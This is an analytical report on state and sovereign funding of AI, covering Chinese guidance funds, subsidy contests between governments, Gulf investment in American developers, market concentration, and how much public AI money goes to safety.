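China's AI industry grew by 40 per cent in 2025 to more than 1.2 trillion yuan, according to China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026). Applications, which made up 55 per cent of the industry, grew slowest, at 22 per cent. Infrastructure grew by 59 per cent, and models and frameworks by 189 per cent from a very small base. One might expect applications to have grown fastest if state support had mainly helped ordinary companies adopt AI. However, prices were falling, so companies could be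 using far more AI while paying only a little more for it.

State-owned companies can also act as customers and distributors. In April 2025 China Mobile set up a joint programme for 21 companies that its fund had backed. Eleven apply AI in particular settings, six supply computing hardware and four supply models. Some Chinese products have also spread abroad. Wang reports that WeRide, a Guangzhou robotaxi company, has permits in eight countries and operates more than 100 vehicles in the Middle East.

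The price of using Chinese models has fallen by more than 90 per cent, but this is harder to credit to the state. Private companies seem to have paid for much of the fall, mainly Alibaba, whose shareholders are willing to wait for a profit. Alibaba's AI lab and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, partly because its Qwen app is expensive to run. That quarterly loss is more than the National AI fund invests in two average years.

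Vouchers might lower prices further, but they don't always benefit users. Qian and colleagues model one company that supplies an AI model and two competing companies that adapt it for their customers. They find that compute subsidies leave consumers better off only when computing and preparing data are already fairly cheap, so subsidies that don't help at first can start to help as computing costs fall. If this analysis is right, Chinese cities may have started handing out vouchers too early, while good chips were still scarce and expensive.

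### When subsidies slow developers down

A subsidised project can also take chips, power and staff that a better developer would have used. Suppose a country has 100,000 good chips, and its leading developers would keep 80 per cent of them busy. If city governments buy 20,000 of the chips for local centres that keep only 30 per cent busy, the country has 70,000 chips in use instead of 80,000. The leading developers lose a fifth of their computing power, which sets them back about four months if that power doubles every year.

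The actual loss is probably smaller, because many of the idle chips in local centres are obscure brands that leading developers didn't want. But chip designers compete for SMIC's limited capacity, so Huawei could have used every wafer that goes into an unpopular processor. Alibaba says rising component prices were one reason for its higher spending, and any state-backed buyer of the same components would have helped push those prices up.

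Beijing's preference for domestic chips involves a similar tradeoff over time. Feng (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that ByteDance raised its 2026 capital budget by at least 25 per cent in the spring and set aside a larger share for domestic chips, partly in response to Beijing's call. If those chips are slower or harder to program, ByteDance's models will suffer now. But the orders also give Chinese chipmakers practice and revenue, which could make every Chinese developer faster in a few years.

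Power is less likely to limit AI development in the western provinces, where electricity is cheap and many data centers are half empty. Skilled engineers are scarcer, and a fund that keeps a weak model company in business also keeps its engineers from joining stronger ones. Those engineers become available when companies close. According to Wang, roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in the past two years. Most of them probably employed nobody who could train a frontier model, so what happens to the few dozen teams that can matters more than the total number of closures.

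## Do governments answer each other's spending?

Major economies often subsidise the same products within a year of each other, though some of this would happen by chance. In AI and chips, governments seem to have reacted more to rivals' export controls and American companies' spending than to rivals' public funds.

### The subsidy contest

Suppose two countries compete for an industry that earns $10 billion in profits, and each would get half if neither government intervened. A subsidy costs $3 billion. If only one government pays it, that country's firms get $9 billion of the profits and the other country's firms get $1 billion. If both pay, the firms split the profits equally again. The table shows what each country has left after paying for its subsidy, in billions of dollars.

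| | B does not subsidise | B subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not subsidise** | A 5, B 5 | A 1, B 6 |
| **A subsidises** | A 6, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

A is $1 billion better off if it subsidises, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both subsidise and end up with $2 billion each, although they could have had $5 billion each if neither had subsidised. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

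The dilemma disappears if subsidies don't win much business. If the only country to subsidise took $7 billion of the profits instead of $9 billion, it would have $4 billion left after paying for the subsidy, so it would do better not to subsidise. A government does even worse if it pays for plants that companies would have built anyway.

Public investment can also benefit the other country. If each subsidy costs $3 billion and produces knowledge worth $4 billion to the rival, each country gets $6 billion when both governments subsidise, compared with $5 billion when neither does. In this example, both countries gain from the contest whenever a subsidy's benefit to the rival is greater than its cost.

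Chips might fit this description, because foundries learn a lot from production abroad. But a country cut off from foreign technology loses sales to subsidised competitors and learns little in return, as Goldberg and colleagues point out, though its chip buyers may still benefit from lower prices. Export controls therefore push the chip industry back towards the prisoner's dilemma. Even a contest that benefits both economies may be bad for safety, since cheaper chips could speed up every AI developer.

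If retaliatory tariffs cost a lone subsidiser $2 billion, it ends up with $4 billion instead of $6 billion, and neither government wants to subsidise first. But each will still subsidise if it expects the other to, because it then gets $2 billion rather than the $1 billion it would get by holding back. The outcome depends on what each government expects the other to do, so a large announcement alone could start a subsidy contest.

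### How often subsidies follow subsidies

The best data come from the New Industrial Policy Observatory, which staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) built with Global Trade Alert, a group that monitors trade policy. In *The Return of Industrial Policy in Data*, Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) used it to study the measures governments introduced in 2023. They found that governments tended to act in sectors where others had already acted, which they describe as tit-for-tat. The IMF, citing this research, reported that when one major economy subsidises a product, there is a 74 per cent chance that another will subsidise the same product within a year.

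*Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis* (Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) extended the data back to 2009 and used a language model to classify governments' motives. The larger dataset has 34,248 measures, about 53 per cent of them from China, the European Union and the United States. The economists tested whether a country added more measures for a product when the product's main exporters already had many. They controlled for anything that affected a whole country or a whole product in a given year, such as a recession or a worldwide chip shortage.

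Between 2009 and 2015, a country tended to introduce about 0.31 fewer new measures for each additional measure in the weighted average of other countries. Between 2017 and 2023, it tended to introduce 0.45 more. The relationship turned positive around 2020, and measures with a national security or supply chain motive explain much of the change.

This result is fragile. The link is no longer statistically significant when the economists analyse the years after 2020 separately and allow for differences between rich and poorer countries. They also have little variation to work with, because their controls remove whatever all countries have in common. Countries' exposure to foreign measures for a product then differs only because the calculation leaves out each country's own measures.

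Martín Espejo (2026), in *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition*, counted how often China, the EU or the United States subsidised a product within 12 months of a subsidy by one of the others. Between 2009 and 2016, they did so in about one-third to two-thirds of cases, depending on the pair of economies. After 2020, the share often exceeded 60 to 80 per cent, particularly when China or the United States went first.

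These shares would be high even if governments ignored each other. Suppose China subsidises a product at random, on average 0.7 times a year. The chance of at least one Chinese subsidy in any 12 months is 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50 per cent, so about half of American subsidies for that product would follow a Chinese one within a year by chance. Martín Espejo finds that the three economies' selective measures rose from about 1,100 a year before 2020 to nearly 1,900. If Chinese subsidies for the product rose in the same proportion, about 70 per cent of American subsidies would follow one by chance. Much of the apparent increase in matching could therefore come from governments granting more subsidies overall.

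The records for China add to this problem. Companies there report subsidies once a year, so if a product's makers receive grants every year, another country's subsidy for that product will almost always appear to follow a recent Chinese one. The database also misses much of the support that Chinese local governments provide, according to Goldberg and colleagues, so it's a poor guide to how guidance funds respond to foreign spending.

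Governments also act at the same time because the same event affects all of them. Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues (2026) report that in the first two months of the war in the Middle East, governments announced at least 305 measures that they attributed to it (*Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively*). Two countries that subsidised fertiliser that spring were probably responding to a shared concern about fertiliser rather than to each other.

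There is better evidence that governments answer subsidies with tariffs. RIETI, a Japanese economics institute, reports that when a Chinese firm's subsidy rate rises by one percentage point, foreign anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties on it rise by two. This response is easier to attribute to the subsidy because foreign officials calculate some of these duties from the subsidies they find. Martín Espejo (2025) found in *The Architecture of Defensive Responses* that American tariffs followed 44 per cent of Chinese subsidies within two years, and Chinese tariff increases followed 42 per cent of American ones, though some of those would also have been coincidences.

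### Chip and AI programmes since 2014

The official reasons for the main programmes are a better guide than the timing, although governments sometimes have reasons they prefer not to publish.

| Date | Programme | Official reason | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Big Fund, phase one | Chips matter for the economy and national security, and China should reach the world's leading level by 2030 | Dependence on foreign chips |
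| October 2019 | Big Fund, phase two | Strengthen the domestic supply chain | American restrictions, though planning started earlier |
| August 2022 | US CHIPS and Science Act | Create jobs, secure supplies and counter China | Chinese spending and the pandemic chip shortage |
| October 2022 | US export controls | Keep advanced chips from China's military | China's technological progress |
| September 2023 | EU Chips Act | Raise Europe's share of world production to 20 per cent by 2030 | The chip shortage, then foreign subsidies |
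| May 2024 | Big Fund, phase three | Draw more capital into the whole chip industry | American restrictions |
| January 2025 | National AI fund | Support the AI supply chain and early-stage companies | The AI boom after ChatGPT, and American restrictions |
| 2025–2026 | EU AI gigafactories | Give Europe the computing power it needs | Private American spending and fear of being cut off |
| 2025–2026 | Korean AI and chip funds | Become one of the world's top three AI powers | The AI boom |
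| 2025–2026 | Japanese AI and chip support | Secure a domestic supply of advanced chips | Dependence on Taiwan, and the AI boom |
| 2025–2026 | British Sovereign AI Unit | Make Britain an "AI maker, not an AI taker" | The AI boom |

Foreign restrictions best explain China's later chip funds. In April 2018 the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American components, which nearly ruined it, and in May 2019 it put Huawei on a trade blacklist. The second phase of the Big Fund followed that October. Officials had begun raising money for it before the ZTE ban, so the restrictions probably made the fund more urgent rather than causing it.

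The third phase is slightly larger than the first two combined. It focuses on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and it came after the United States had stopped selling China its best versions of both. A test that covers only the previous 12 months would count this phase as a response to the EU Chips Act, which took effect eight months earlier, and miss the American export controls of October 2022.

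The CHIPS Act is the clearest case of a government responding to a rival's spending. The White House promised that it would "counter China", and companies that accepted grants had to agree not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. But the law came eight years after the Big Fund started, and Congress passed it only after the pandemic left carmakers without chips and worry about Taiwan grew.

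It is also unclear whether Chinese subsidies were unusually large. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds that manufacturers based in China receive relatively more subsidy than their competitors, mainly through grants and cheap loans. In Goldberg and colleagues' estimates, China's chip subsidies were not exceptional for the size of its market, but the estimates leave out much of the local support.

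The export controls are part of this sequence, though they cost the American government almost nothing. Weeks before they took effect, Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. A government that hears this from a rival has a strong reason to fund its own chip industry, whatever the rival spends on subsidies.

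The National AI fund was probably not a response to a foreign fund. It registered in January 2025, four days before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres, so it can't have been a response to that plan either. The fund and Stargate had both been in preparation for months and followed the same AI boom.

Three weeks after Stargate was announced, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, presented a plan for gigafactories, which are very large AI data centres. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that when bidding opened in July 2026, officials were offering €10 billion of public money and hoping for another €20 billion from private investors. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called access to computing power on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe". McNeil also reports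 that European leaders fear other countries could use Europe's dependence on their technology against it. President Trump has attacked the EU's technology rules, and China has restricted sales of minerals that the industry needs.

The gigafactories will do little to end that dependence, because their chips will be American. They will also do little to match American spending. The €10 billion is about what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend in six days, and *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) puts the money actually committed at about €1 billion. Seven sites with 100,000 chips each would need about 12 per cent of Nvidia's annual output.

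South Korea's plans are much bigger. In December 2025 it launched a 150-trillion-won National Growth Fund for AI, chips and other industries, with half the money from government-backed bonds and half from private investors. In 2026 it followed with a $951 billion public-private plan for chips, robots and AI data centres, according to Global Trade Alert. Samsung and SK Hynix, which make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, would presumably have paid for much of the 2026 plan anyway, because AI companies are buying all the memory they can get.

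Japan promised in late 2024 to provide more than 10 trillion yen for AI and chips by fiscal 2030, including its aid to Rapidus. Britain set aside up to £500 million for its Sovereign AI Unit to help British AI companies grow. That is far too little to compete with foreign programmes, and British ministers talk mostly about the jobs and influence the country would lose without its own AI companies.

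If rivals' public funds explain so little of this spending, an agreement to limit subsidies wouldn't slow it much. China would still want its own chips while American controls remain, and Europe would still worry about American technology companies, which don't need public money.

### Would self-sufficiency calm the rivalry?

State funds might reduce tension if they made governments feel safer. A country that can make its own chips has less to fear from an embargo, so it has less reason to stockpile chips or to treat every foreign breakthrough as an emergency. Nobody has tested this for AI, but it's a reasonable account of what Japan wants from Rapidus. The Japanese government is trying to secure a supply of advanced chips, not to build a superintelligence before anyone else.

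Governments can also share projects instead of duplicating them. EU members will match the EU's money for AI gigafactories, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Seven shared sites should waste less than 27 national programmes would. But sharing sites doesn't reduce competition with the United States or China, and a larger common budget might make Europe a more serious competitor.

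Tight budgets could limit the contest too. China's local funds have often missed their fundraising targets, and most of the gigafactory money has not yet arrived. But Martín Espejo finds that subsidies kept rising in China, the EU and the United States while their public debt grew. Debt seems to limit how much money arrives more than how much governments announce.

The main objection to self-sufficiency is that China and the United States restrain themselves when they depend on each other. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that Western makers of chips and weapons need. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend several of their newest restrictions for a year. Both had a reason to stop because each could badly hurt the other.

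Suppose a government would gain an advantage worth $3 billion by cutting off a rival's chip supply, but would lose $5 billion when the rival cut off its minerals in return. It will keep selling the chips. If public money builds mines and refineries that reduce the loss to $1 billion, the government will be better off imposing the ban. The United States has begun making such investments. In 2025 the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer. China's chip funds weaken American leverage in the same way.

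This restraint works only if the dependence is mutual. When one side is far more dependent, the other can exploit that, as Washington did with ZTE. The Big Fund might then make relations more equal and perhaps more stable. But China will take years to catch up in chips, and American officials may want to use their advantage before they lose it.

Self-sufficiency in chips would also make an agreement on AI harder to enforce. If China still needed foreign chips, other countries could withhold them when it broke a limit on training large models. Once China could make enough good chips at home, those countries would have to rely on inspections and trust. Self-sufficiency would also lower the economic cost of a war over Taiwan, because neither China nor the United States would need the island's chip plants as much.

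### Did the 2026 talks cover subsidies?

Subsidies don't seem to have been on the agenda when the United States and China discussed AI in September 2026. In *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, published in July, Li (2026) expected the talks to cover frontier models, intellectual property theft and the risks of open-source AI. Afterwards, the two governments agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits, hold another round in November and set up a communication channel, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

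The omission is a little surprising, because this first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' regular trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman listed tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the truce from late 2025 among the topics of the wider talks. Subsidies were not on that list either. Neither government has much reason to raise them while both are buying shares in chip companies.

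World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit subsidies but are hard to enforce. They ban subsidies that require a company to export or to use domestic goods, and let countries challenge other subsidies that harm their industries. CITP, a British research centre on trade policy, calls enforcement "diplomatically impossible", since every major economy is doing something similar. A country that loses a case can also block the ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019.

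Tariffs are a more realistic penalty, but they work better against chips and cars than against AI, because nobody pays customs duty when a company abroad downloads a Chinese model. The WTO's subsidy rules apply only to goods, and most AI models and rented computing power count as services.

State-directed funds have another advantage over grants under these rules. Buying shares doesn't count as a subsidy if the government invests on terms that a private investor would normally accept. The National AI fund bought its stake in Moonshot in a round with other investors, presumably at the same price, so a foreign government would struggle to prove that the deal was a subsidy.

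## Do state funds concentrate AI in fewer firms or spread it?

State funds both concentrate AI in fewer firms and spread it. In China, local funds helped many firms enter the market, while national money now goes to some of the survivors. Gulf funds have invested mainly in the largest American developers. Public computing programmes help smaller developers, but they buy most of their equipment from the same few suppliers.

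### How to measure concentration

A market is concentrated if a few firms have most of it. Economists often measure this by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the results. Five firms with 20 per cent each score 2,000. If one of the five has 60 per cent and the others have 10 per cent each, the score is 4,000.

How concentrated AI development appears depends on the measure used to calculate developers' shares. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) compared developers by valuation, which reflects where investors expect the profits to go. Fundraising in 2026 was very concentrated. AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of the year, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), and about 52 per cent of that went to Anthropic and OpenAI in three rounds.

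Usage can look more spread out. Fortune (2026) reported that at one point in July 2026, six of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter came from six different Chinese companies. But OpenRouter mostly serves developers who shop around between models, so its rankings probably understate the big American companies' share of usage.

Concentration in chips and cloud computing is usually measured by shares of output and capacity. Chip and cloud suppliers also own stakes in AI developers, so counting the developers as separate firms makes the industry look less concentrated than it is. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27 per cent. Anthropic's stock-market filing projected that Amazon would own 14.7 per cent of the company and Google 13.7 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon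 at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). ProMarket reports that Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and xAI.

Concentration between countries is usually measured by computing capacity. The United States and China have over half of the world's data centre capacity, and perhaps as much as two-thirds, according to International Energy Agency figures that Chen cites.

### Who survived China's shake-out?

China had at least 130 language models by mid-2023, but the rush to build them left far fewer serious developers. KrASIA lists six start-ups that became known as the "AI tigers": 01.AI, Baichuan, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Zhipu. They spent much less than large technology companies such as ByteDance.

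In January 2025, 01.AI gave up training the largest models. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, predicted that only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would remain as China's major developers, according to TechNode (2025). Caixin Global (2025) reported that several of China's "AI tigers" had left the contest by December because of its cost.

Lee's forecast has been too low so far. Wang names eight Chinese developers that are finding customers abroad: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Zhipu. The phone maker Xiaomi, also in the July ranking, is a ninth developer. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American frontier champions, but must be using a looser standard for China. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* also describes three new entrants,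 all big companies from other parts of the technology industry that have started building their own models.

Market investors mostly determined which AI firms got funding. Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan on revenue of 724 million, but it could keep raising money because its shares rose more than 570 per cent above their offer price after it listed in Hong Kong (Fortune, 2026). *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026 with Tencent's backing. That is about 80 times what the National AI fund is known to have invested in the company.

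The state may have had more influence as a customer than as an investor. Huxiu reports that Chinese model companies' largest source of revenue is installing models on customers' own servers, mainly for governments, state-owned enterprises and other large organisations concerned about privacy. Zhipu earned about 74 per cent of its revenue this way last year. Some of those customers were private, but a start-up without government contacts would have struggled to match Zhipu's sales.

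The National AI fund bought into DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the most important developers, only after both had succeeded, so it reinforced the market's choice. Local funds probably had the opposite effect, because city support keeps weak developers in business longer.

The strongest developers are also beginning to escape the price war. Zhipu roughly doubled the price of access to its models in the first half of 2026, and usage still grew 40-fold. If others can do the same, the survivors will need less state support, and the gap between them and the rest will grow.

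### Gulf money in American developers

The most active Gulf investor is MGX, which Abu Dhabi launched with its sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the emirate's deputy ruler, chairs MGX. Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX closed a $49 billion fund in July 2026, $4 billion above its target. Not all of this is state money, since the investors include pension funds and other large institutions as well as sovereign wealth funds from the region, according to 卜 in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*.

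The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) first invested in Anthropic in September 2025. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had previously ignored. Zawya reports that QIA then joined the company's next two funding rounds.

| Date | Developer | Size of round | Gulf investors |
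|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | QIA |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | MGX, QIA |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | MGX (co-leader), QIA |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | MGX (co-leader) |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | MGX, QIA |

MGX had already backed OpenAI in 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026) reports that the March investment was MGX's fifth follow-on in OpenAI. In October, OpenAI was discussing another $30 billion with MGX and the asset manager BlackRock, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (2026).

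A single investor may contribute only a small part of a large funding round. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing a contribution of hundreds of millions of dollars to the February round, which would be about 3 per cent of it at most. But early shares have become very valuable, and MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic at the end of the company's first day of trading in November. The Associated Press put the company's value that day at roughly $1.75 trillion, so MGX must own more than 1 per cent of it.

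Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, is a less visible shareholder. The Chinese site that published 卜's article also reported in June that Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti sovereign funds were putting billions of dollars into the stock-market listing of SpaceX, which had merged with xAI. Outside the Gulf, Singapore's two state investors, GIC and Temasek, both took part in Anthropic's May round, which GIC co-led, according to GIC (2026).

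These investments add to the lead of companies that were already ahead, though perhaps not by much, because private investors wanted the same shares. MGX's investments in data centres may add more, because they help to build capacity that might not otherwise exist. MGX is one of OpenAI's partners in Stargate. It also bought Aligned Data Centers with other investors, and they have committed a further $5 billion to expand it. In Abu Dhabi, OpenAI is building a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. Chen points out that OpenAI announced it in May 2025, less than a week after Washington agreed to give the Emirates and Saudi Arabia access to leading American chips.

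Some of this construction reduces concentration. Stargate gave OpenAI an alternative to Microsoft's cloud, and Vaithyanathan notes that Britain's competition authority counted it as evidence that OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft. In France, MGX plans to develop up to three gigawatts of computing capacity with the state bank Bpifrance and Mistral, a much smaller developer that will get priority access to it.

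### Public money for private chips

American support for AI mostly helps firms that don't need it, according to *The Big AI State*, Chen's paper for the research institute Data & Society. Private investors were already willing to pay for data centres, but the government has reduced their risks with cheap land, loans and tax breaks. Exempting computer equipment from tariffs also cost the government an estimated $19 billion in 2025. The exemption saves companies money in proportion to what they import, so the biggest buyers gain the most.

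The US government also wants other countries to buy American AI as a complete package, from chips to applications, and offers loans and insurance to encourage them. A country that accepts may get a data centre sooner, but will find it harder to combine American chips with a model from a local company.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)*, a 2024 essay collection, similarly argues that public computing programmes in many countries, even those meant to give researchers an alternative to private companies, end up working with these companies because they control most of the chips, clouds and expertise. The pilot of America's National AI Research Resource, for example, invited AI companies to donate computing power through a marketplace that the National Science Foundation hosts. Researchers who learn to use one company's cloud on donated credit may well become its paying customers.

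This argument is stronger for suppliers than for developers. Suppose a government spends $100 million on computing time for 100 university groups. Most of the money may go to Nvidia and a cloud company, but it barely changes their size, while each group gets a million dollars' worth of computing it might never have afforded. The programme does more to spread AI research than to concentrate supply. It won't create new frontier developers, though, because a million dollars is far too little to train a leading model.

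Governments can also avoid the commercial clouds by building their own computing centres for AI, as India and Japan have done. India's AIRAWAT is tiny compared with the capacity of a large technology company, but the AI Now collection finds that its discounted access still appeals to start-ups because demand greatly exceeds supply.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have probably spread AI much further than public computing has. The American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, and Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. For many routine tasks, cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less than the best ones, according to a Mozilla executive quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). State funds contributed little to this spread, because DeepSeek and Moonshot were publishing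 their models before the National AI fund invested in them. Users also still depend on the few companies that can afford to train the next version, and any of those companies could stop publishing its models.

Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, expects public money to spread AI between countries as well. As governments spend more on defence and on AI they can control themselves, smaller countries could develop strong companies, especially in applying AI rather than advancing the frontier. Bego calls these conclusions speculative and warns that a world with more AI powers may be less stable.

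### Fewer rivals or fewer checks

Having fewer developers should reduce the pressure to cut corners, but that pressure may persist even with only three. In Gan's model, three competing labs get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, while a rule binding all three would extend it to 69 months. Reducing the field from dozens of developers to three would leave most of that gap if the three still raced.

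A better argument for concentration is that it makes oversight easier. Inspectors can get to know three companies much more easily than 30, and no government can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

But a small number of developers would have a lot of power. If one company supplied most of a country's AI, its customers would have no alternative, and a government that relied on the company's systems would hesitate to shut them down. Rivals also help expose each other's failures. Vaithyanathan warns that new developers are already losing their independence, because the fastest way to get money and computing power is through the same three or four providers. Since late 2023, competition authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight deals between AI developers and large technology companies. They found that nearly all the deals fell outside merger law, which applies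 when one company controls another and largely doesn't cover smaller stakes.

Open publication might spread AI without speeding up its development. In Gan's model, open source slows the labs to the pace of the common rule, presumably because a lab gains little by being first if everyone else gets its results. Today's open-weight models don't slow the leading labs, which keep their best models closed and so keep the advantage of being first.

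### When one fund owns several rivals

MGX owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, and in xAI through SpaceX. Owning shares in competing AI companies is common among private investors too. At least 95 investors have put money into both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An earlier WIRED analysis, summarised by NDTV, found that investors in both companies made up almost 42 per cent of OpenAI's investors.

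In theory, investors who own stakes in rival developers should want less competition. Suppose that rushing out a new model costs one developer $1 billion and wins it $3 billion of profit from a rival. An investor with 2 per cent of only the first developer gains $40 million, but one with 2 per cent of both loses $20 million and would rather the developer waited. In Gan's model, the slower pace maximises the labs' combined payoff, which is also the goal of an owner with equal stakes in all of them.

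No evidence shows that shared ownership has slowed any AI developer. Economists have studied shared ownership of airlines for years and still disagree about whether it raises fares. Investors also have little power to hold AI companies back. A PitchBook analyst told WIRED, in *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides*, that each investor's stake in these companies is so small that it has less inside information and influence. At Anthropic, a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

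MGX may not want a slower race. It owns data centres as well as shares in developers, so it earns more when they all buy more computing power.

The large technology companies have bigger stakes and a clearer reason to compete less hard. If Anthropic takes $1 billion of profit from Google, Google's shareholding gives it a claim to about $137 million of that. Google's shares generally carry no votes, but it also supplies Anthropic with computing power. Britain's competition authority found that Microsoft's investment and its role as a supplier gave it a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy, though not control. If shared ownership ever tempers the race, it will probably do so through companies like these rather than through a sovereign wealth fund.

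## How much public AI money goes to safety, and on what terms?

Governments spend much less on AI safety than on AI development, at least where their budgets allow a comparison. Safety gets about 12 per cent of the money in Britain's main AI plan and 2 per cent in Canada's. The best-known conditions on public funding for AI and chips concern where companies build, whom they share technology with and who gets the profits.

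### Five budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and researches ways to make them safer. The European AI Office mainly enforces the law, and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) promotes American AI as well as testing it. Comparing their budgets directly would therefore be misleading. The table gives a percentage only where the safety money is part of a larger AI budget.

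| Country | Money or staff for safety | Wider public spending on AI | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £240 million for the AI Security Institute, 2026–2030 | £2 billion AI action plan, including the £240 million | 12% |
| Canada | C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$2.3 billion AI strategy, including the C$50 million | 2% |
| United States | $11 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026 | $5 billion pledged for AI in science | Not comparable |
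| European Union | 71 staff in two units of the AI Office | €10 billion for gigafactories | Not comparable |
| China | No total available | 60 billion yuan in the National AI fund | Unknown |

The British plan and its £240 million for safety come from the 2025 spending review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The technology ministry planned to pay the institute £60 million a year until 2030 to maintain its current operations, down from £66 million in 2025/26 (DSIT, 2025). After inflation, the institute's funding would have fallen every year.

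The 12 per cent may be too high, because the action plan is only part of Britain's AI spending. The UK government reports that UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over the same four years. If none of that overlaps with the action plan, the institute's share is just under 7 per cent, though some of the £1.6 billion may pay for safety research at universities.

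In October 2026 the British government gave the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That would raise its budget by half if it covers the same four years. But ministers had also just announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI sovereignty (SC Media UK, *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*), so safety's share of public AI money may not have risen.

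Collins (2026), in *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, describes the October package of about £600 million as largely for defence against health and security threats from AI. It includes £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defence. This money could reduce the harm from AI without making any model safer. A laboratory that detects a new pathogen protects people even if AI developers do no safety work, but it gives those developers no reason to do more. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which is more than the government is contributing to biosecurity. The credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value.

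Canada's C$50 million will pay for tracking new risks and evaluating models, according to HTN (2026), and the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promises that the evaluations will be transparent. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* lists the money among several top-ups to existing programmes. The same strategy puts 14 times as much, C$700 million, into subsidies for companies' computing costs, according to CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026). The gap was wider in 2024, when The Logic reported C$50 million to found the institute and C$2 billion for computing, 40 times as much.

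CAISI's $11 million budget is about a seventh of its British counterpart's £60 million, which is about $80 million at the October 2026 exchange rate. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The stated purpose is to accelerate innovation, spread American AI abroad and keep America dominant in the market. The money would also pay for testing models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and for studying Chinese models. Someone who wants a slower race might not count all of this as safety spending.

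The law that funds CAISI in 2026 also provides at least $55 million for AI research and measurement at CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Federal Budget IQ. It also provides $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, nearly three times CAISI's budget, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The $5 billion reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) is for using AI in science, so not all of it should be counted as money for more capable models. Other agencies, including the National Science Foundation, also fund safety research that isn't in CAISI's budget.

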